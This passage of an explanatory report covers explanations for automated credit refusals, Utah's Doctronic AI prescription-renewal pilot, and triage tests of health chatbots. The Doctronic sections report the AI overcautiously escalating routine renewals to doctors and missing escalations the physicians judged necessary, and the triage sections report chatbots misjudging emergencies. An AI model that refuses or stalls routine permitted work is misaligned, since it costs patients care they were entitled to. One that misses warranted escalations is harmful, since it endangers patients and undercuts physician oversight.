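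The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in a 2022 circular. Under the circular, a lender can't excuse a failure to give reasons by saying it doesn't understand its model well enough. The National Fair Housing Alliance still cited the circular in comments to Congress in August 2026 (NFHA, 2026). In 2023 the CFPB added that lenders can't simply pick the nearest reason from the CFPB's sample form. For instance, if a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation.

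A lender that uses a report from another company must also name that company, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. The same rental history can therefore come with different rights, depending on how the lender obtained it.

### What changed in 2026

Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit after a major change to Regulation B, which *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* (National Mortgage Professional, 2026) dates to April 22, 2026. The CFPB removed the "effects test", which had been in the rule since 1977. Under that test, a lending practice could be illegal if it disadvantaged a protected group without good reason, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. According to NCLC, the change followed an April 2025 executive order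 that told agencies to abandon this kind of liability.

Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race or sex. National Mortgage Professional also told lenders that the CFPB's guidance on adverse action notices and AI still applies.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' AI. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

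That criticism concerns enforcement more than applicants' rights. A bank that can't give specific reasons violates Regulation B regardless of what the OCC tells its examiners. But applicants can't open a bank's files as examiners can, so if examiners don't compare notices with the scores behind them, a bank could send wrong reasons for years without anyone noticing.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave two speeches on AI in November 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026) and one on *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). PYMNTS reported a warning from the Fed and Barr that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. For example, a model that marks down gaps in employment could penalize women who stopped work to have children, even if it never receives information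 about sex.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has put more emphasis on access to credit. In a July speech, she said the Fed's role is to encourage responsible innovation while keeping banks safe and sound, according to Orrick's *Fed vice chair for supervision ties responsible AI adoption to financial inclusion* (2026). She also suggested that AI could help people who have little credit history but enough cash flow to repay, as quoted in International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026).

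The two positions concern much the same data. A record of steady rent payments can help someone without a credit card get a first loan, while gaps in that record can count against a legally protected group. None of these speeches or frameworks gives a refused applicant a right to a human reviewer.

### Colorado's rules from January 2027

Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, goes further than federal law in showing applicants the data behind a refusal. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose clearly when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. If AI denies a loan or a new account, the bank must show the customer all the data it used and provide a way to correct mistakes.

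Colorado's 2024 version of the law also let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. Crosman's summary of the amended law includes a right to correct data but leaves unclear whether the right to appeal remains. A right to correct data doesn't guarantee a human decision, since a bank could correct an applicant's income in its files and still leave the refusal in place until the applicant applied again.

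### One refused application

In an invented example that illustrates the differences, a self-employed electrician applies for a $12,000 loan to repair a roof, repayable over three years at 12% interest, or about $399 a month. The electrician lets the lender read twelve months of bank transactions. According to International Banker, a model can turn such records into variables like average income, how much it fluctuates, and how often the account is overdrawn.

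The lender approves applications that score 105 points or more, refuses those below 70 and escalates the rest to an underwriter. The electrician scores 80.

| Factor | Electrician | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadiness of income | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Overdrafts | 15 | 27 | 28 |
| Length of account history | 20 | 24 | 29 |
| Debt relative to income | 33 | 29 | 26 |
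| Total | 80 | 110 | 101 |

The commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods of finding the principal reasons in a score. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who just passed. For the electrician, those are steadiness of income (18 points short) and overdrafts (12 points short). Another is to compare the applicant with everyone who applied, which makes the two largest gaps overdrafts (13 points) and length of account history (9 points). Both methods are lawful, but a lender that reports two factors from the score would give the electrician a different pair of reasons depending on which it used.

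The score falls between the cut-offs, so the system escalates the application. The underwriter sees from the account summary that the electrician has $310 left each month after regular commitments. That won't cover a $399 payment, so the underwriter refuses. Because the application went through both stages, the notice gives reasons from both: irregular income, overdrafts, and too little left after regular commitments.

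The $310 figure is wrong because the system treated a single $1,800 van repair as a regular expense, spread over the year at $150 a month. Without that mistake, the electrician has $460 left, which covers the payment with $61 to spare. The lender might still refuse, but it could no longer give the same reason.

The notice still describes the lender's decision accurately, because the underwriter did refuse because of the $310. Anyone checking the notice needs to establish whether the lender relied on the stated reasons and whether those reasons were true of the applicant. The lender needs to record different facts to answer each question.

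| Stage | What the lender should keep | What someone can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The transactions, their source and date, and the category of each payment | Whether the van repair was a regular commitment |
| Score | The model version, inputs, points for each factor and cut-offs | Whether the same inputs still produce 80 points |
| Escalation | The trigger, the time and the name of the underwriter | Why the application went to a person |
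| Underwriter's decision | What the underwriter saw, the calculation and the reasons as written at the time | Whether the $310 led to the refusal or became the explanation later |
| Notice | The text, the date and the method for choosing reasons | Whether the notice matches the score and the underwriter's reasons |

Regulation B requires much but not all of this. The lender must keep the application, the recorded information used to evaluate it, and the notice with the reasons for 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision. The period is 12 months for most business loans, but only 60 days for businesses with revenue above $1 million, unless the business asks in writing for the reasons or asks the lender to keep the records. A lender that learns an agency is investigating it must keep the file until the matter ends.

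The rule doesn't specifically mention model versions or the points for each factor. Its commentary lets a lender that decides purely by computer keep only the items it entered into the system, without the rest of a written application. In the electrician's case, the lender would still have the entry its model received, "$310 left after commitments", but might not have the transactions that disprove it, including the van repair. A lender can also lawfully delete a consumer's file almost three years before the Act's five-year limit for suing runs out.

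In the EU, it would be harder to argue that a machine alone refused the loan, because the underwriter made a separate calculation and could have approved it. But the $310 came from the same system as the score, and checking the total against the payment did not test that figure. Any lender whose reviewers work from summaries runs the same risk. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks are letting AI draft loan memos as well as score borrowers, often without updating their own rules. An underwriter who reads only the memo will repeat any mistake in it. The experiment on LendingClub applications could not show such errors, because it counted every human decision as correct.

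### Whether the reasons help applicants contest a refusal

Consumer groups and courts defend explanations mainly because they help people challenge decisions. The CJEU reasoned in Dun & Bradstreet that people who can't understand a decision can't effectively contest it. International Banker makes a similar argument about AI credit models, which may err even when they use richer data. Neither source shows how often an explanation leads a lender to reverse a refusal.

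An explanation can serve two purposes, and each requires different information. If the electrician wants to do better next time, it helps to know what would have changed the score. Raising steadiness of income to the level of applicants who just passed would add 18 points, for a total of 98, which is still below the cut-off of 105. Improving overdrafts to that level as well would bring the total to 110. The notice names both problems but does not indicate that the electrician would have to fix both to get an automatic approval. Explaining how a change in the data would affect the result, as the CJEU suggested, could make that clear.

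To contest this refusal, the electrician needs to see that the van repair was counted as a regular commitment, but the US notice doesn't have to show this. Someone with an irregular income may well believe the stated reason, "Too little money left after regular commitments". The electrician could ask the lender to reconsider, but would have to guess what to complain about. Under Colorado's law, the data behind an AI denial should reveal the error if the lender discloses the individual payments and not only the total. In the EU, the electrician could request their personal data and check it.

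NCLC wants Congress to hold lenders to their existing duty to explain refusals, require them to disclose AI use, and give applicants a right to dispute the decision. That would address the gap in this example better than longer notices would, because a lender could list ten reasons and still leave out the payment that matters.

Explaining the model itself is harder, because an explanation that an applicant can easily understand is usually too simple to verify. CK received a simple explanation, and it appeared to be false. The expert's formula and comparison scores would have helped show this, but most people couldn't use them without an expert of their own. The CJEU's approach gives the applicant the simple version and lets an authority or court examine protected details. This seems sensible, although it depends on someone bringing a case or an authority deciding to investigate.

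Regulators sometimes also use "explainability" to mean how well a bank can understand the way data inform its decisions, as Barr did when he warned about opaque credit models in 2023 (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). A bank may understand its model thoroughly and still send the applicant a notice of little use.

An explanation given to one applicant cannot reveal a pattern across thousands. A lender could correctly cite irregular income in every notice while its model refused far more people from one ethnic group than from another with the same ability to repay. Consumer and privacy groups raised this concern before the CFPB removed the effects test. Because lenders keep their algorithms secret, a statistical analysis of who gets loans may be the only way to detect the problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025). Such an analysis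 can still be evidence of intentional discrimination, but intent is much harder to prove when a model found the pattern by itself.

Human review doesn't automatically solve these problems either. If the electrician asks for a second underwriter and that person sees the same $310, the answer probably won't change. A reviewer who can see the transactions could find the mistake in a few minutes.

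## Prescription renewals in Utah: an AI that refers some requests to doctors

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company. The patient must already have a prescription for one of about 190 medicines, many of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes or asthma. The AI can renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to prescribe anything new, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and it must escalate doubtful requests to a physician.

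Only licensed professionals may prescribe in Utah, so Doctronic got an exemption through the state's regulatory sandbox, which lets officials waive certain rules for a limited time while a company tests a product. The agreement that the Utah Department of Commerce published is headed "draft", but the state's AI office, its licensing division and Doctronic all signed it in October 2025. Schedule A lists the rules the state waives. Schedule B is Doctronic's proposal for the workflow, triggers and reviews, and the company must follow it.

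### One request, step by step

Levothyroxine, the thyroid medicine, is on the list. Under the agreement, a patient who wants another 90 days of it goes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | If there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Doctronic tells the patient that they are dealing with an AI, how it will use their data and where to complain to the state | The patient can't continue without acknowledging the notice |
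| Identity | The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside service | The request ends, and the patient gets an email address for technical support |
| Medicine | The patient sends a photo of the label or bottle, and software reads the name, drug and dose | The request ends in the same way |
| Prescription history | Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records | A newer prescription with a different dose or schedule goes to a physician |
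| Questions | The AI takes a medical history focused on the medicine | Signs of a complication go to a physician |
| Decision | The AI applies clinical guidelines | Cases outside the guidelines go to a physician |
| Sending | The renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy, at first only after a physician has checked it | The pharmacist can send it back to a physician |

The questions cover the exact medicine and dose, the condition it treats, how well it works, side effects, other drugs, allergies and symptoms. They also cover recent changes in the patient's health, including whether the patient has had the right blood tests. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that in the version Doctronic launched, patients confirm they are in Utah and share a selfie and photo ID, and the site lists their medicines.

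If the software can't read the label in the photo, the request ends with neither a renewal nor an escalation to a doctor. Statistics that cover only decided requests will leave it out.

Doctronic doesn't notify the patient's usual doctor. Matt Pavelle, the chief executive, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that patients are responsible for telling their doctors. But the company sends its renewals to the Surescripts network, where any connected health record system can find them.

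### What sends a request to a doctor

Part 3B of Schedule B sets out the triggers, including requests from patients and pharmacists. Doctronic has to mark its renewals as AI-generated so that pharmacists can recognize them. The AI must escalate on its own initiative in three situations:

- the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow
- the system finds conflicting information
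- the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine

If the thyroid patient mentions palpitations, that should trigger the rule on complications. The rule on complexity is much harder to check, because the agreement doesn't define complexity or give the thresholds. Someone reading the log of a renewal can see that the complexity rule wasn't triggered, but can't tell from the agreement whether it should have been.

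Utah's telehealth law requires providers to be able to refer patients elsewhere when medically necessary. Under Schedule A, the AI meets that duty if it follows part 3B, so vague triggers in that part make it harder to show that Doctronic broke the law.

In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed much more precise triggers for three medicines that prevent blood clots: apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Before each renewal, the AI would ask the patient about signs of bleeding (such as unusual bruises or blood in the urine), neurological symptoms, newly started painkillers that increase the risk, and recent or planned procedures. If the patient answered "yes" to any question, the request would go to a physician. An auditor could check compliance from the log alone by looking for renewals that followed a "yes".

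### Three phases and the first 250 patients

Part 3C reduces the amount of physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Afterwards |

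On Liu and Liu's scale of clinical autonomy, phase one is level A2, where a clinician approves each action, and phase two is already A3.

Published accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, gives it as the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives 250 requests for each group of medicines. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in JAMA Health Forum, gives 250 patients in total.

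The agreement's wording supports reading the first 250 patients as a total across all medicines. Schedule B mentions them twice, the second time as patients "processed through the system", and never ties the number to a group of medicines. The list of medicines has nine classes, so counting by class would require 2,250 cases with prior review instead of 250, and 9,000 with later review instead of 1,000. The head of the AI office can amend Schedule B in writing, so the state may have since agreed to a different count, but the published text does not contain one.

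Even after reaching 250 patients, Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase one can end. The state's licensing division and AI office told the medical board this in an April letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Schedule B lists what to measure: the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. It sets no minimum for any of them.

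The state set firmer conditions for a later pilot by another company, Legion Health. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. They can disagree at most four times in the first stage and nine times in the second.

### What Doctronic has to record and report

Doctronic must log "every decision point" in the system and keep the logs available for review. It also has to send the AI office a monthly report, which includes:

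- the number of requests the AI accepted and the number it denied
- how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed with the AI
- complaints from users and trends that Doctronic's physicians noticed
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, without personal details

The list has no separate count of escalated requests, although Doctronic must track escalations by patients and pharmacists from phase two onward. Doctronic must also report the results of each phase and any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". If a bad renewal sends a patient to an emergency room, the reports will therefore include it only if Doctronic learns of the visit. A final report is due within 30 days of the end of the agreement.

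About three months after the launch, the state had received two monthly reports, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in each case where its physicians disagreed with the AI as none, minor, or minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

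Schedule A exempts Doctronic's AI from the requirement that telehealth providers in Utah create a medical record for each patient, keep it and make it available to the patient. The state can inspect the logs, but a patient who wants to prove that they told the chatbot about a symptom, such as palpitations, has no right under the telehealth law to a record of the conversation. The agreement leaves privacy law and patients' right to sue in place.

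The state also agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if the physician had no direct contact with the patient. So from phase two on, a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who has not seen the request, and the name on the bottle won't show who, if anyone, reviewed the decision.

Doctronic's terms of service made complaints even harder. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause that ruled out malpractice liability and to a cap on damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Researchers who examined the terms for an article published at the end of August still found a cap on damages and mandatory arbitration, according to Nonalgorithmic.

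### The May results per 100 requests

The state published the first five months of results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, as TechTarget reported. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the state's data, they judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. Converted to 100 requests, the results look like this:

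| | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalated | 19.3 | 8.7 | 28 |

The AI and the physicians therefore agreed in about 85 of 100 cases. The 8.7 overcautious cases were unnecessary escalations. A physician saw each of the 6.5 disputed renewals before it went out, so these were not strictly missed escalations. Without that review, the AI would have sent them to the pharmacy.

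If every disputed renewal needed a physician, 25.8 of every 100 requests did, and the AI would have missed 6.5 of them, a missed-escalation rate of 25%. It also escalated 8.7 of the 74.2 requests that didn't need a physician, an unnecessary-escalation rate of 12%. The missed-escalation rate is more worrying than "91% agreement" suggests, since most requests are routine and easy to get right.

The 25% is a rough estimate. Some of the disagreements may have been about minor points, which would make the true rate lower. But the physicians saw the AI's recommendation first, and automation bias may have led them to approve some renewals they would otherwise have questioned. They also worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare noted that the sample was small. The state can still count missed escalations directly in phase one, because physicians read every file.

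State officials have emphasized the opposite error, too much caution. Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, said Doctronic had been overly cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, called this overcaution good. Overcaution is safer for patients, but the two sets of disagreements suggest that the same system can be too cautious about simple cases and not cautious enough about dangerous ones.

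### The figures to September

On October 22, the Utah public radio station KUER published figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns.

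Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is less than 26%, far below the 72% in the May data. The two percentages probably have different denominators. The 72% covers requests on which the AI reached a decision, while the 2,317 may also include requests from people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that wasn't on the list. If the AI still recommended renewal in 72% of decided cases, and physicians approved nearly all of those, the AI reached a decision on at most about 830 requests. In that case, most of the requests that the AI didn't complete never reached a doctor as escalations. Without a breakdown of the other 1,700 or more, no one can calculate the pilot's escalation rate.

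The 13 renewals are few, but they are harder to dismiss than the disagreements in May. One physician's objection may reflect a difference of opinion between doctors. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so some disagreement would be unavoidable. A difference of opinion is a much weaker explanation when two physicians both object on safety grounds. If physicians reviewed all of the fewer than 600 completed renewals, the 13 make up at least one in 46.

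Such errors would be hard to find in phase three. At the volume reported up to September, a 10% sample would contain about seven renewals a month. If one renewal in 50 were unsafe, roughly seven out of eight monthly samples would contain no unsafe renewals.

### How 97% relates to 91%

Doctronic now cites 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events, figures that Nonalgorithmic describes as the company's own. No obvious calculation from the May data gives 97%. Physicians agreed with 91% of recommended renewals and with 85% of all the AI's choices. Counting every overcautious escalation as agreement, because it did no harm, raises the 85% only to 93.5%.

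The AI may have improved. But if the 97% covers recommended renewals over the whole pilot, there must have been at least twice as many of these renewals after the May data as before, even if physicians agreed with every later one. Doctronic may also have changed what counts as a disagreement. If it counted only renewals that both physicians rejected, the 13 cases would give an agreement rate of just under 98%. That is close to the company's figure, but the match may be a coincidence.

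So the 97% doesn't contradict the 91%, and it isn't evidence of progress until Doctronic states which cases that figure covers. The state should be able to settle this, because the monthly reports must give separate agreement rates for accepted and denied requests.

In January, a spokesperson for the Department of Commerce had given Axios an even higher figure, saying that the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. That figure probably comes from a study that Doctronic cited in its proposal, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Those visits were not prescription renewals, and the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of them.

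The state is now checking the renewal data with ten volunteer clinicians. Their review will be more informative than Doctronic's if they judge the requests before seeing the AI's recommendations.

### The medical board's demand for suspension

The state's medical licensing board found out about the pilot only after it had started. In a letter on April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend it immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that otherwise people could stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had not consulted them.

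The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce said its main reason was that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal in phase one, so patients were already receiving the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch and that the board's role was advisory. It offered to show the board the pilot's data, including agreement and escalation rates. Doctronic's proposal had already promised to share its results with the board.

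The reply answers the board's objection only during phase one. The board objects to renewals without a physician's assessment, which is how renewals would work in phases two and three. Review by a Doctronic physician also falls short of what the board described if the physician only reads the AI's notes and doesn't speak to the patient.

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program was a doctor. The state has since assembled an advisory group that includes several clinicians.

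### Data the system does not see

Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the medical board, often finds after six months that a patient's history has changed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. The AI can ask about symptoms, but the first sign of an ulcer may be in a blood test or a hospital letter.

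Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi made this a general objection in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026, writing that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). They found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes.

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had acknowledged that Surescripts shows only which medicines a patient has received, while a full health record can also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. It also acknowledged that missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for.

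The office considered three options:

| Option | What would happen |
|---|---|
| A | No renewal unless Doctronic can retrieve the patient's health record or the patient accepts a free telehealth appointment |
| B | Doctronic recommends one or the other, and a patient who declines gives a reason but can still get a renewal |
| C | No change |

The office recommended B partly because of access, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and may have no record to retrieve. It also pointed out that ordinary renewals often involve little information. Clinicians covering for a colleague approve requests from a queue with limited review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill for up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a prescriber's approval.

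This comparison is partly fair, because a new system shouldn't have to meet a standard that existing care fails to meet. But the office itself noted that pharmacists and emergency doctors can see and sometimes examine the patient, which gives them information a chatbot lacks. An emergency refill also covers a short gap in treatment, whereas Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90 days.

The office's other main argument is weaker. The office said full records would add little safety because the list of medicines already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But levothyroxine is on the list, and doctors use blood tests to set its dose. Nonalgorithmic also names sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug that needs blood tests. Under the memorandum's own proposal, patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of their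 first refill, and patients on the three blood thinners would need current laboratory values before each renewal.

Those proposals suggest a partial answer to the objection. A system without access to a test result can still escalate because the result is missing. For example, a rule that sent a physician every levothyroxine request without a recent thyroid test would not require access to the patient's whole record. It would produce more escalations, many of them unnecessary, and the physician would have to obtain the result or order a test.

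This would not work for facts that nobody knows to look for. If a hospital diagnosed kidney disease last month and the patient doesn't mention it, no field in the request is empty and no trigger fires. A phase-one physician who sees only the same answers and dispensing history would miss it too, so high agreement between physicians and the AI is not evidence that such errors are rare. Measuring how common they are would require comparing the AI's decisions with patients' full records or with what later happened to them.

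The state has acted on some of the concerns. Its slides list changes to the pilot, including stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care and the removal of one drug. The memorandum had called for removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that several medicines, including one for that condition, had come off the list.

### The current phase and Utah's later pilots

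The pilot's phase was last clearly confirmed in July 2026, when Perrone reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Nonalgorithmic's article of November 19 mentions no change, so the pilot appears to still be in phase one, although 2,317 requests very likely came from more than 250 patients. The need to demonstrate safety could explain the delay. A count by drug class could also explain it, but at the pace up to September, 2,250 renewals would take almost three years. The agreement runs for 12 months from October 24, 2025, and can be extended once by up to 12 months. The state has presumably extended it, since the service was still open in November.

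Utah has authorized AI systems for other clinical tasks. Legion's system renews prescriptions but may not handle benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. These triggers are far easier to check than Doctronic's threshold for complexity.

In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI to issue first prescriptions as well as renewals. The pilot is run by Nolla Health and covers acne, according to Lund (2026) in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that the pilot has three stages and that doctors must still review every case. The AI has less to rely on for a first prescription than for a renewal, because no clinician has already chosen the drug and no earlier treatment shows how the patient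 responds to it.

The state is also adding a pilot in physical therapy after childbirth and bringing in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the program (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). In its slides, the state asked the medical board, which had learned of the first pilot from the news, to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

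## Medical advice: a chatbot for patients and an alert system for clinicians

Utah's prescription AI can hold back a renewal until a physician has reviewed it. A tool that only gives advice cannot do this, so its warnings protect a patient only if somebody acts on them. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives its warnings to patients. AI Consult, which the clinic network Penda Health built for its clinics in Nairobi, gives them to the clinician seeing the patient.

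When ChatGPT Health tells someone to go to an emergency department, it doesn't notify the hospital. AI Consult alerts a clinician who already has the case, and the most serious alerts require the clinician to look at it again before continuing. Neither tool escalates quite the way a lending system does, and both can still miss serious cases or give unnecessary warnings.

### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

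Two days after the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing how well the chatbot judged urgency. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. Three physicians assigned each case to one of four levels:

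- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

For half of the cases, the physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels.

The researchers then varied the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. The 16 combinations produced 960 prompts. In each prompt, the researchers instructed the chatbot to answer with a single letter and a confidence figure, even if it would normally ask questions first.

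These are the results for the cases with only one correct level:

| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B, weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C, 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D, emergency | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% figure appeared in news coverage such as Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026), and in AAFP's article for family physicians, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. But it is based on 64 answers about only two conditions. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

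The researchers later added cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and the chatbot chose the emergency department in all 128 answers. Including those cases lowers the share of missed emergencies to 33 of 192, or 17%. Because the researchers chose the mix of cases, neither percentage estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in ordinary use.

The number of answers also makes the test look larger than it was. In the review file that Ramaswamy and colleagues published, one of the journal's reviewers objected that the 16 variants of a case hardly count as separate tests if they don't change the answer. In cases with two acceptable levels, however, the share of answers that shifted rose from 3% to 13% when family or friends made reassuring comments. Race and gender had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out a meaningful effect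 of race.

The chatbot's confidence would not have helped anyone find the errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and it did not predict which answers to the same case were correct.

The chatbot gave overly urgent advice to 64.8% of people who were safe at home. Digital Health reported this as the share told to seek immediate care, but the figure also includes people told to see a doctor in the next few weeks. The chatbot was too cautious in 61 of 64 non-urgent answers when it had only symptoms, and in 22 of 64 when it also had test results.

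### Crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can also show a "Help is available" banner below its answer, with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios in which the patient had suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers.

In one scenario, the patient had thought of a specific suicide method. The banner appeared all 16 times when the prompt gave only symptoms, but never when it also included normal laboratory results, which don't show whether a suicidal patient is safe. The banner never appeared in two other scenarios with an identified method.

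The banner appeared in 17% of answers when the patient had identified a method, 24% when the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 6% when the thoughts were passive, such as wishing not to wake up. One scenario produced all of the appearances in the 24% group. The researchers told the reviewers that the pattern was "paradoxically inverted" relative to severity, but their counts are better evidence that the banner was unreliable than that it favored milder cases.

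Newer tests of chatbots' written advice are more reassuring. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot one message with all the relevant facts about a psychiatric case. The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of all the errors, 97% were overestimates of urgency.

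In the 23 missed emergencies, the chatbots often recognized that the person was deteriorating badly, but cited the absence of active suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. They reported high confidence every time. Unlike most real requests for help, the test messages were typically over 500 words long and left nothing for the chatbot to ask about. The test did not cover crisis banners, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the ones it uses.

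### How the answer format changes the result

Patients rarely ask a chatbot to reply with one letter. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on one variant of each of the 60 original cases. It used the original prompt and three variations.

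| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Missed emergencies, four cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 84% | 21% |

The same models therefore missed between 17% and 50% of the same four emergencies, depending on the format. In every missed emergency in the third row, the model advised the patient to be seen the same day. The scale has no level for "today", so the two language models that scored the free text rated these answers C, which means within 24 to 48 hours. The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so some of the difference may come from changes in the advice itself.

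The direction of the effect also varies. In an earlier experiment with 17 scenarios of their own, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three models chose emergency care for an asthma attack in 0% to 24% of answers when they had to pick a lettered option, and in 100% when they could write freely. They first concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures, but withdrew that general claim after the rerun.

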